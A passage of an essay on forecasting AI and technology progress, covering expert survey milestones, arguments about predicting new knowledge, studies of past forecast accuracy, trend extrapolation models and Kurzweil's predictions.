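| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | By 2033 | Done by about 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | By 2033 | Done by 2023 |
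| Drive a truck | 2027 | About 2035 | Partly done: driverless trucks have used some Texas highways since 2025 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 kilometers on two legs | 2028 | By 2033 | Done in 2026, judging by a longer race |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | By 2033 | Hard to judge |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 | Done in 2025 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | After 2050 | Not done |
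| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 | Done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Done in 2026 |

Seven of these milestones have a date from 2016 and a fairly clear outcome: laundry, translation, essays, running, the Putnam contest, surgery and theorems. They form 21 pairs, and in 18 of them it is clear which task came first. The 2016 respondents ordered 11 of those pairs correctly and 7 incorrectly, while guessing would get about 9 right. Five of the seven mistakes involve laundry, and without it the respondents were right on 11 of 13 pairs. These are only seven of the survey's 32 tasks, so the ratio is weak evidence, but it shows that the predicted order was far from random. The order did contain a few very large errors, mostly about mathematics and physical work.

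Researchers kept making these errors as they gained more experience with AI. In the 2023 results, they expected AI to fold laundry before it could win the Putnam contest or find and patch a security flaw in widely used software.

### Mathematics arrived early

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The 2016 survey had predicted that AI would reach this level around 2050.

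The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The surveys of 2023 and 2024 asked when AI could solve one of these, or another long-standing unsolved problem, without further human input. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of doing so by 2050. By December 2024, that date had moved to about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

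The respondents' median forecast still left room for an early solution. With the exponential waiting times used earlier, a median of 30 years gives about a 4 percent chance of success within 21 months, so the early solution was about 12 times as likely under a rival forecast of 50 percent. The Putnam and theorem milestones were also reached decades early, but the three are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than three independent misses would be.

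People who followed AI closely did not do much better. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already learning to solve, and problems that require a new idea. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result.

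A panel of experts was more open to the possibility in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the panel gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the question more loosely, as whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving such a problem. Under that wording, a mathematician's solution would count if AI had helped a lot, so the panel would presumably have given AI a lower chance of solving one alone.

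### What the respondents got right

The surveys look much more accurate on the overall pace of progress. The essayist Scott Alexander joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that recent progress in AI had surprised everybody but the 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey. Levermore (2023) checked their predictions in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* and judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones by March 2023, while the respondents had expected 9. The forecasts would have been less accurate if every predicted time had been longer or shorter by a factor of 1.5.

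This praise needs some qualification, because a forecaster could get the number of milestones right while predicting the wrong ones. Levermore also gives a Brier score, which does depend on which milestones AI reached. It is 0.19 in one version of the analysis and 0.21 in another. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the respondents knew something about the order, but not much.

Surveyed AI researchers predicted some individual tasks well. In 2016 they expected AI to be capable of winning the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. In 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model by 2028, and AI agents could do both by 2026.

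Later surveys did not always improve on earlier ones. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with 2016, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. According to a summary of Alexander's essay, the 2022 respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached, so researchers who publish at AI conferences evidently don't keep track of every part of the field.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to have changed respondents' expectations about when AI would write a bestseller, but not about when it would prove publishable theorems. Among respondents who named the year in which they expected even odds, the date for a bestseller moved about six years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for theorems hardly moved, although the statistical uncertainty was about seven years in either direction.

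### Why proofs came before laundry

The best-known explanation is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals' senses and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people find seeing and moving easy even though both require an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it may not be hard in itself but only seem so because people are bad at it.

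This fits laundry and surgery, as well as electrical wiring, which respondents in 2023 did not expect AI to install in a new house until about 2040. But it does not explain the whole order. Recognizing objects and understanding speech are old or deeply practiced human skills, and neural networks became good at both years before they could prove new theorems. Running is an even older skill, and in April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese electronics company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human record. Moravec's book was nearly 30 years old when the first survey took place, so the respondents could have known about the paradox, yet they still put laundry near the top of the list.

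Some of the apparent errors come from how the surveys asked their questions. Half of the respondents named a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. In 2023 the forecast for human-level performance on all tasks was 34 years away in the second format, compared with 17 in the first. This kind of effect changes the dates much more than the order, because the organizers used both formats for every task and combined the answers.

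Comparing forecasts for tasks with forecasts for occupations is riskier. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people before surgery and AI research were automated. These forecasts can't both be right, since surgeons and AI researchers do tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but because of it, the predicted order of "surgeon" and "prove theorems" may partly reflect the format of the questions.

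The definition of "feasible" also makes some forecasts impossible to check. Perhaps a leading laboratory could have built a fast laundry robot by 2022 if it had made this its main project for a year, but none did. AI has, however, done the work described in the mathematics questions, and no reading of those questions reconciles the forecast of 2054 with the actual date of 2026.

Ease of checking explains more. To train a model on mathematics, a company can have it attempt a problem many times, use a program to compare the final answers with the correct one, and adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely. For a complete proof, a proof-checking program can check the work, or, as with DeepSeekMath-V2, a second model trained to grade proofs. All of this happens inside a data center. A robot that folds one shirt a minute gets only 1,440 attempts a day, and something has to check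 each result and crumple the shirt again for the next attempt.

This also explains the running robot, because a clock measures speed exactly and engineers can train the robot's movements in a simulator. Cloth is much harder to simulate. Computer programs, too, are easy to test automatically. Essays and translations fit this explanation less well, because no program can reliably tell a good essay from a mediocre one. AI learned to write and translate from the huge number of examples that people had already written. Laundry and surgery have had neither an easy way to check results nor nearly as many examples in a form that a robot can learn from.

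This explanation benefits from hindsight, but the 2016 respondents had one strong clue. Two months before that survey, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players after training on millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. To apply the lesson to mathematics, a forecaster would also have had to foresee where a model's first correct proofs would come from, because a model that never produces one gives the training program nothing to reward. Language models could make sensible first attempts largely because they had already learned from the mathematics, computer code and arguments on the web.

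## Whether new knowledge can be predicted in principle

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey could have learned more from AlphaGo than they did, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future would be unpredictable even to forecasters who used every clue. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have shown, "for strictly logical reasons", that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its next stages.

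1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The first premise is hard to dispute after cases like the transistor and PCR. The second is the key step, as Mises Wire, an economics website, points out. Popper supports it by arguing that we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. Suppose a chemist predicts that colleagues will establish next year that a certain compound conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. Nobody can establish something false, so good grounds for this prediction are also good grounds for believing that the compound does this. A chemist who has those grounds already has the knowledge that was supposed to arrive next year.

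This reasoning supports only a weaker claim than the second premise. A doctor whose drug trial ends in March can predict that the team will know by April whether the drug works, without knowing the answer. Grounds for belief can also be stronger or weaker. When European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, physicists already had a detailed theory of the Higgs boson and thought the machine would probably find it, which it did in 2012. They could predict what would be discovered because the idea already existed and needed only to be confirmed.

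Popper accepted that his argument rules out predictions of historical events only to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

### The Stone Age wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed an example of Popper's in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub. But by describing the wheel, the speaker has invented it, so the invention is no longer in the future. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept.

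MacIntyre's argument applies only to radically new concepts. People imagined flying machines long before anyone built one, but he answers that this took only the familiar ideas of a bird and a machine. By this standard, much technology isn't radically new. The sociologist William Ogburn observed in *Social Change* (1922) that the telegraph combined known coils, batteries and circuits with a code that had its own forerunners. Brain emulation and AGI also had names and descriptions decades before anyone could build them, so the wheel example doesn't rule out forecasting them as goals.

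The difficulty of predicting new knowledge is more of an obstacle to forecasting how people will reach a goal than to forecasting the goal itself. Even if every part is familiar, 1,000 parts can form about 166 million different groups of three. A forecaster could describe any one of these groups but could not examine them all, and so would remain in something close to what Rosenberg calls ignorance.

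The Stone Age speaker could also have avoided the problem by predicting that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. This prediction is less informative because it specifies a purpose but not a mechanism. It might still have been well founded if many people were struggling with heavy loads and trying new methods.

MacIntyre's second argument starts from the logician Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can sort every statement of arithmetic into those that have a proof and those that don't. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because the proofs published in that time will have some maximum length, and a computer could in principle check every text up to that length. Church's theorem does not rule out this search, though it would take impractically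 long. A program that finished it would have found the proofs itself, so it would have made the discoveries rather than predicted them. But no logical obstacle prevents a program from guessing which statements will soon be proved and being right 80 percent of the time.

MacIntyre gives a historical example, saying that nobody could have rationally predicted the theorem behind modern computing that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Nobody could have written out Turing's proof in advance, but the question it answered had been famous since the mathematician David Hilbert posed it in 1928, and Church answered it independently within a few months of Turing. Someone who knew how many good logicians were working on it might reasonably have expected an answer within a decade.

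### Discoveries made twice

People often make the same discovery independently at nearly the same time. In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and two experimenters liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877. When several people independently find the same thing at nearly the same time, something available to all of them has probably just made it possible.

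The sociologist Robert Merton thought this applied to science in general. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. In 1961 he had gone further and suggested that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), meaning that more than one person would make them independently. When only one person makes a discovery, it may be because the news spread before anyone else could make it. Henry Cavendish's work provides a kind of test, because he left many of his results unpublished and other scientists later made many of the same discoveries without him.

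The list also includes discoveries that people made many years apart. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. That is evidence that the discovery would have come without Mendel, but a forecast off by 35 years would have been little use. Ogburn and Thomas say that most of the widely separated dates have special explanations, but a forecaster would have to know those explanations in advance.

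Even a high rate of simultaneous discovery would not show that discoveries come promptly. Suppose that a number of discoveries become possible in some decade, and that each one has on average μ independent discoverers during that decade. In the simplest model, the share of them with exactly k discoverers is

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

If μ is 1, two or more people make 26 percent of the possible discoveries, one person makes 37 percent, and nobody makes the other 37 percent. More than a third of the possible discoveries would therefore remain unmade, even though 42 percent of those made would be multiples, which could look to historians like strong evidence of inevitability. For the unmade share to fall to 5 percent, μ would have to be 3, and 84 percent of the discoveries made would be multiples.

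This model probably overstates how predictable discoveries are. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for cases in which several papers independently displaced the same earlier work, so that later researchers cited the new papers instead. They agree with Merton that breakthroughs usually have more than one discoverer, but they found that a few have far more than the model predicts, possibly because some discoveries are much easier to make than others. If half of all discoveries had an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half 0.2, the overall average would still be 1, but 49 percent of them would have no discoverer.

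The measure that Li and colleagues used has weaknesses, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without having found the same thing. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) adds that one missing citation can move a paper from the bottom of the scale to the top, and that the measure can hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other. It still agrees that simultaneous discoveries may be common.

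Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are "poorly identified" because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists, or how good, it takes to make a solution likely within a given period. He warned that if funders cut supposedly wasteful duplication and paid only one team to work on a problem, the discovery might not come in that period.

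Ogburn saw a similar difficulty with inventions. The airplane could not be built until there was a light, powerful engine, but it also depended on many other things, and he thought it was hard to describe them fully enough to explain why the airplane did not come ten years earlier. Simultaneous discovery suggests that an invention often follows soon after its last prerequisite. A forecaster then has to predict when that prerequisite will arrive, and it may itself be a discovery.

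### Programs with a deadline

Some large projects have reached their goal close to a date named years in advance. In November 1941, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that, with every possible effort, atomic bombs might be available in quantity within three or four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two in August. In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003.

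The usual reply is that people already knew the necessary principles when these projects began. Chemists had found a way to read DNA sequences in 1977. By the time of Kennedy's speech, a Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth, and the physics of a trip to the Moon was centuries old. Physicists in 1941 knew that uranium atoms could split and release neutrons that would split others.

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented the idea, but he did not know which element would sustain one, and he spent years on unsuitable candidates such as indium. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the paper that led to the discovery of fission in uranium. Szilard understood the problem as well as anyone, yet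 he gave up just as others were finding the fact he lacked. Three years later, a committee that knew this fact could predict to within a year when the bomb would be ready.

Engineering still produced surprises. In 1944 the bomb's designers learned that plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple design they had planned, and they had to develop a much harder one. Uranium would still work in the simple design, so the surprise did not have to delay the first bomb.

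These deadlines were also partly decisions. By 1966 the US government was giving NASA more than 4 percent of the federal budget, largely because Kennedy had named a date. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* describes two of MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability. People cannot predict their own future choices, and social life is strategic, with rivals trying to outguess one another. A government removes some of the first kind of uncertainty when it commits to a project. The second kind is why American engineers in 1940 did not know about jets that Germany had already flown and Britain was building.

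Successful programs are a biased sample, because governments prefer to fund projects that look feasible. Governments sometimes misjudge feasibility. In 1969 American campaigners took out newspaper advertisements that compared curing cancer to reaching the Moon and urged the country to conquer the disease by 1976, its 200th birthday. They thought the main things missing were money and planning. Congress greatly expanded cancer research in 1971, but biologists did not isolate a human cancer gene until the early 1980s, and cancer turned out to be many diseases. It is reasonable to trust a date more when the principles are known, but experts can be wrong about whether they are.

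### Vinge's confidence in the outcome

Vernor Vinge's forecast is an extreme case of predicting a goal without its mechanism. In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that people would "soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He considered this outcome more certain than the technical process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

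Popper's argument does not refute Vinge's prediction of an intelligence greater than ours, since Vinge did not claim to know which discoveries would produce it. The two even agree that we cannot predict what comes afterward, because if we cannot anticipate our own future knowledge, we can hardly anticipate that of something more intelligent.

In *Technological Singularity*, a republished version of his 1993 essay, Vinge (2013) writes that science might succeed by several means, "and this is another reason for having confidence that the event ...". But extra routes add little confidence if they share a prerequisite, and most of Vinge's needed much better computers. Inventors in earlier centuries tried to build perpetual motion machines with wheels, weights, magnets and water, but this variety did not make success more likely because every design broke the same law of physics.

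Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that confidence like Vinge's comes from beliefs about history more than from technical knowledge. They are political scientists, and they divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", with a strong and a weak version of each position. Someone who expects AGI soon, they argue, has to defend three claims:

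- that intelligence can exist outside biology, and that people could recognize it;
- that long stretches of history are a sound basis for predicting technology;
- that technology will keep progressing exponentially, which requires innovations to outpace the new bottlenecks that a more complex world creates.

Vinge, a strong transformationalist in their terms, would have to be certain of all three. They think that science cannot settle any of them.

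Their historical examples show how much a forecast depends on the choice of pattern. The American historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a law about the progress of thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics who expect growth to level off also assume that a pattern will hold. One of them, Theodore Modis, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States it is now around 92 percent. Kurzweil also assumes a pattern when he says that a new S-curve will always follow the last one.

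Fisher and Severini are right that Vinge could not have derived certainty from the technology of 1983. Their objection is weaker against someone who claims only a high probability. That person needs reasonable confidence in each claim, but does not need the third in full, because steady progress could also lead to AGI, only later. Part of the disagreement also now depends on evidence rather than on one's view of history. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that systems which learn from human behavior will not do better than humans. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which counts heavily against that view.

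Belief in AGI can help to bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable will compete to build it first. Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing worked in a similar way. A forecast that attracts money may therefore come true sooner than the evidence behind it justified, but money cannot make a physically impossible technology, such as a perpetual motion machine, work.

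### How much distrust of dates the argument supports

The logical argument applies to a forecast date only when the technology depends on a discovery whose content is unknown. Suppose that engineers need eight years to build something whose principles they understand. They may be late, but they can base their estimate on similar projects. Now suppose that they also need a new principle before they can start, and that such principles take 20 years on average to find, with the same chance of success each year. They then have an 80 percent chance of finding the principle between 2 and 46 years from now, and of finishing the product between 10 and 54 years from now.

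Thinking harder about a missing principle will not do much to narrow the range of dates when it might be found, because anyone who could say what the principle was would already have found it. Forecasters can still give a wide range by counting the people working on the problem and looking at how long comparable problems took. For AGI, how wide the range should be depends largely on whether more computing, more data and ordinary improvements to present methods will be enough, or someone still has to think of something new.

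## The record of dated technology forecasts and of trend extrapolation

We can judge how wide a range of dates should be partly from the accuracy of past forecasts. People have published dated technology forecasts for more than a century, and several researchers have checked them, reporting success rates from 14 percent to 76 percent.

### Checking old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the subject of the prediction made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

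In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average grade high enough to count as accurate. The best grades went to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining got some of the worst.

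Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they expected that share of the list to come true. They also listed "less likely" innovations, with odds between about 17 and 83 percent, so they must have given everything on the main list odds above 83 percent. On this reading they were hugely overconfident. Someone who gives 92 percent to each of 100 forecasts, of which 45 come true, gets a Brier score of 0.47 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. In their defense, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

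*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest success rate. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about what ground forces would have by 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields, giving partial credit where a forecast was partly right, and the average score was 0.76. A statement counted as entirely true if a system anywhere in the world had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

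*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter test. The event had to happen within a margin of the forecast year equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, this means between 1997 and 2003. About 38 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. Of the nine forecast attributes tested, only the time horizon and the method significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen. Experts were best at predicting whether it would, as they produced the most forecasts that eventually came true.

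They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This finding presumably covers only events that have happened. If so, it leaves out the forecasts that were most clearly too early, whose predicted events still haven't happened.

### Why the success rates differ

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent comes from different definitions of a successful forecast. Suppose someone in 1990 predicts a weapon for 2020 and an army has it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they allow an error of nine years on a 30-year forecast and the weapon came 15 years early.

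Even an excellent forecaster would often fail the stricter test. Take the exponential waiting times used earlier, and suppose that a forecaster always names the true median year. Half of the events will happen by that year, but the share that fall within 30 percent of the horizon is only

2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3) = 0.21.

The 14 percent figure for long-range forecasts is therefore less damning than it seems. The 38 percent figure for shorter-range forecasts suggests that forecasters had information about timing, perhaps because some of the technologies were already in development.

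Kott and Perconti scored only technologies that somebody had predicted, so a technology that surprised everyone did not lower the average score. This weakness matters a great deal for spillovers. They call it perhaps their most profound limitation and say that failing to forecast a technology is just as serious as forecasting one that never arrives. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other, so a general who read all five sources in 2000 would still have had to decide which to believe. Two of the sources expected that a laser on a combat aircraft would be able to destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles.

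Small samples are another problem. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study in which forecasters in 1981 predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. The forecasters were right about 13, or 72 percent. Someone who tossed a coin for each would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time.

Muehlhauser later looked for studies of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, and concluded in an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but whether it came true depends on what counts as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check their work, so they had little reason to be careful. The studies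 also have no good baseline. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting easy things, and nobody can tell how much skill the score reflects without knowing what an ordinary informed person would have predicted at the time. Muehlhauser did not find the random baseline in Fye and colleagues' study convincing. Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up on long-range forecasts by some of the same researchers, and he does not think it supports major conclusions either.

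One of his examples shows that even a precise forecast can receive conflicting verdicts. In 1972 someone predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year and reached 380 in about 2005. The forecast was wrong that the level would reach 380 by 2000, but its figure for that year was off by just 3 percent. By the rule of Fye and colleagues it was a success, because the five-year error was well under 30 percent of the 28 years between the forecast and its target date.

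These objections make it hard to say what share of long-range forecasts come true. They matter less for comparisons within a study, where the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. The most consistent of those comparisons concerns computing.

### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright's experts rated about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti also found higher average accuracy for sensing, command systems and electronic warfare (0.87) than for weapons, vehicles and protection (0.65). Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

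Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because people in 1967 could already see sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost. Two years earlier, the engineer Gordon Moore had pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, which became known as Moore's law. The earlier history of computing fits this explanation. Before 1950, when there was hardly any trend to extend, informed people thought a few computers would satisfy world demand.

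But forecasts about computers may also have been easier for other reasons. Many businesses already had computers in 1967, so pervasive use required wider adoption of an existing technology, whereas hibernation required biological knowledge that nobody had. Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious". If steady trends make technologies predictable, then extrapolating trends should also give good forecasts outside computing.

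### How the error of a trend forecast grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. Their basic model is

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t,

where y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from drawing a straight line through the data, because a forecaster who draws a line expects a technology that has fallen behind to catch up. In a random walk, it continues from wherever it is, so one bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

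To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate μ and extend that rate for τ years. This can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the next τ years accumulate, which adds τ to the variance of the error, measured in units of K². The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong. It has a variance of 1/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The total is

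τ + τ²/m.

With ten past observations, the variance is 10 + 100/10 = 20 units at ten years and 20 + 400/10 = 60 units at twenty. Doubling the horizon triples the variance, so the typical error grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. For solar panels K is 0.15, so the forecast price is typically off by a factor of about 2 at ten years and about 3 at twenty. In practice the forecaster must estimate K from the same few observations, which makes the squared errors look larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7 here.

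Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. The list includes many chemicals, as well as transistors, DNA sequencing, milk and nuclear power. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past date, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast every later cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

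The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they added this effect, the model described the errors well at almost all horizons. At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. More past data improved the forecasts, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

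This is the best evidence that some technology forecasts deserve trust, because the method includes an estimate of its own uncertainty and thousands of forecasts support that estimate. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide which ones were improving, and a forecaster at the time would not have had that history. They excluded nuclear power, for example, because it became more expensive. More important, the method needs data on past costs, which don't exist until somebody makes the technology. In 1960, nobody could have applied the formula to telephone-grade optical fiber.

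The paper also includes a real forecast of solar panel prices, made from data up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt. The central forecast was that the price would keep falling by about 10 percent a year, which works out to about $0.15 in 2030. The model gave a 5 percent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 panels sold for around $0.10 per watt, so prices fell faster than the central forecast but stayed inside the model's 95 percent range.

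Forecasters could also use Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total quantity produced so far instead of to the date. It offers little protection against a bad forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when either Wright's law or extrapolating by date gives a wrong forecast, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

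Farmer and Lafond's figures also help to explain why computing was easier to forecast. The yearly shocks to transistor costs had a standard deviation of 0.24, four times that of the plastic PVC. But transistor costs fell so much faster (μ was −0.50, compared with −0.07 for PVC) that the shocks made less difference to forecast dates. Dividing the typical error in log cost by the yearly change converts the error into years. If a trend based on ten observations predicts that a technology will reach some price in ten years, the date is typically off by about two years for transistors, four for PVC and seven for solar panels.

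A steep trend also makes many more things possible. From 1967 to 2000, these rates would make transistors about 15 million times cheaper and PVC only 10 times cheaper. Kahn and Wiener could be vague about what people would do with computers and still be right, because almost anything that needed cheap computing would become affordable. Albright's explanation therefore looks largely correct, except that computing's trend stood out more for its steepness than for its steadiness.

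### When one technology replaces another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues that a technological trend continues even after the technology behind it reaches its limits. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, he says, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off, which keeps the overall trend going.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the 20th century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. The machines used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. If this pattern holds, a forecaster can predict when computing will reach a given price without knowing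 which hardware will provide it.

Kurzweil explains the pattern as a feedback loop. He assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Under these assumptions, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, progress is faster still.

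The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. If knowledge became harder to find as it accumulated, and grew at a rate proportional to the square root of V, computing power would increase only with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves make a similar objection about brain science in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They say that the brain is getting harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, an effect they call the "complexity brake".

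Kurzweil's dated forecasts are a partial test of trend extrapolation. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy the same speed around 2023. That year a leading graphics card for gamers cost about $1,600 and could do about 6.6 × 10^14 low-precision operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly a fiftieth of what he had forecast. That is a delay of about six years if performance per dollar doubles every year, or about 11 if it doubles every two years. Computing kept getting much cheaper, but the pace did not pick up as he expected.

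He was less successful at naming the next technology. He thought it "obvious" that circuits built in three dimensions would follow flat chips, and gave carbon nanotubes as one example. Most of the progress since then has come from silicon chips that do more arithmetic in parallel, including graphics chips. The trend continued for some time even though he was largely wrong about the hardware, which fits his argument.

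Kurzweil's claim that the law applies to all technology is much harder to accept. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, about a later book, says that he seems to have cherry-picked his examples. Farmer and Lafond give some counterexamples. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. Aircraft are an even better counterexample because their technology did change. Jets replaced propellers and the speed record kept rising, but no other crewed jet airplane has beaten the record that Lockheed's SR-71 set in 1976.

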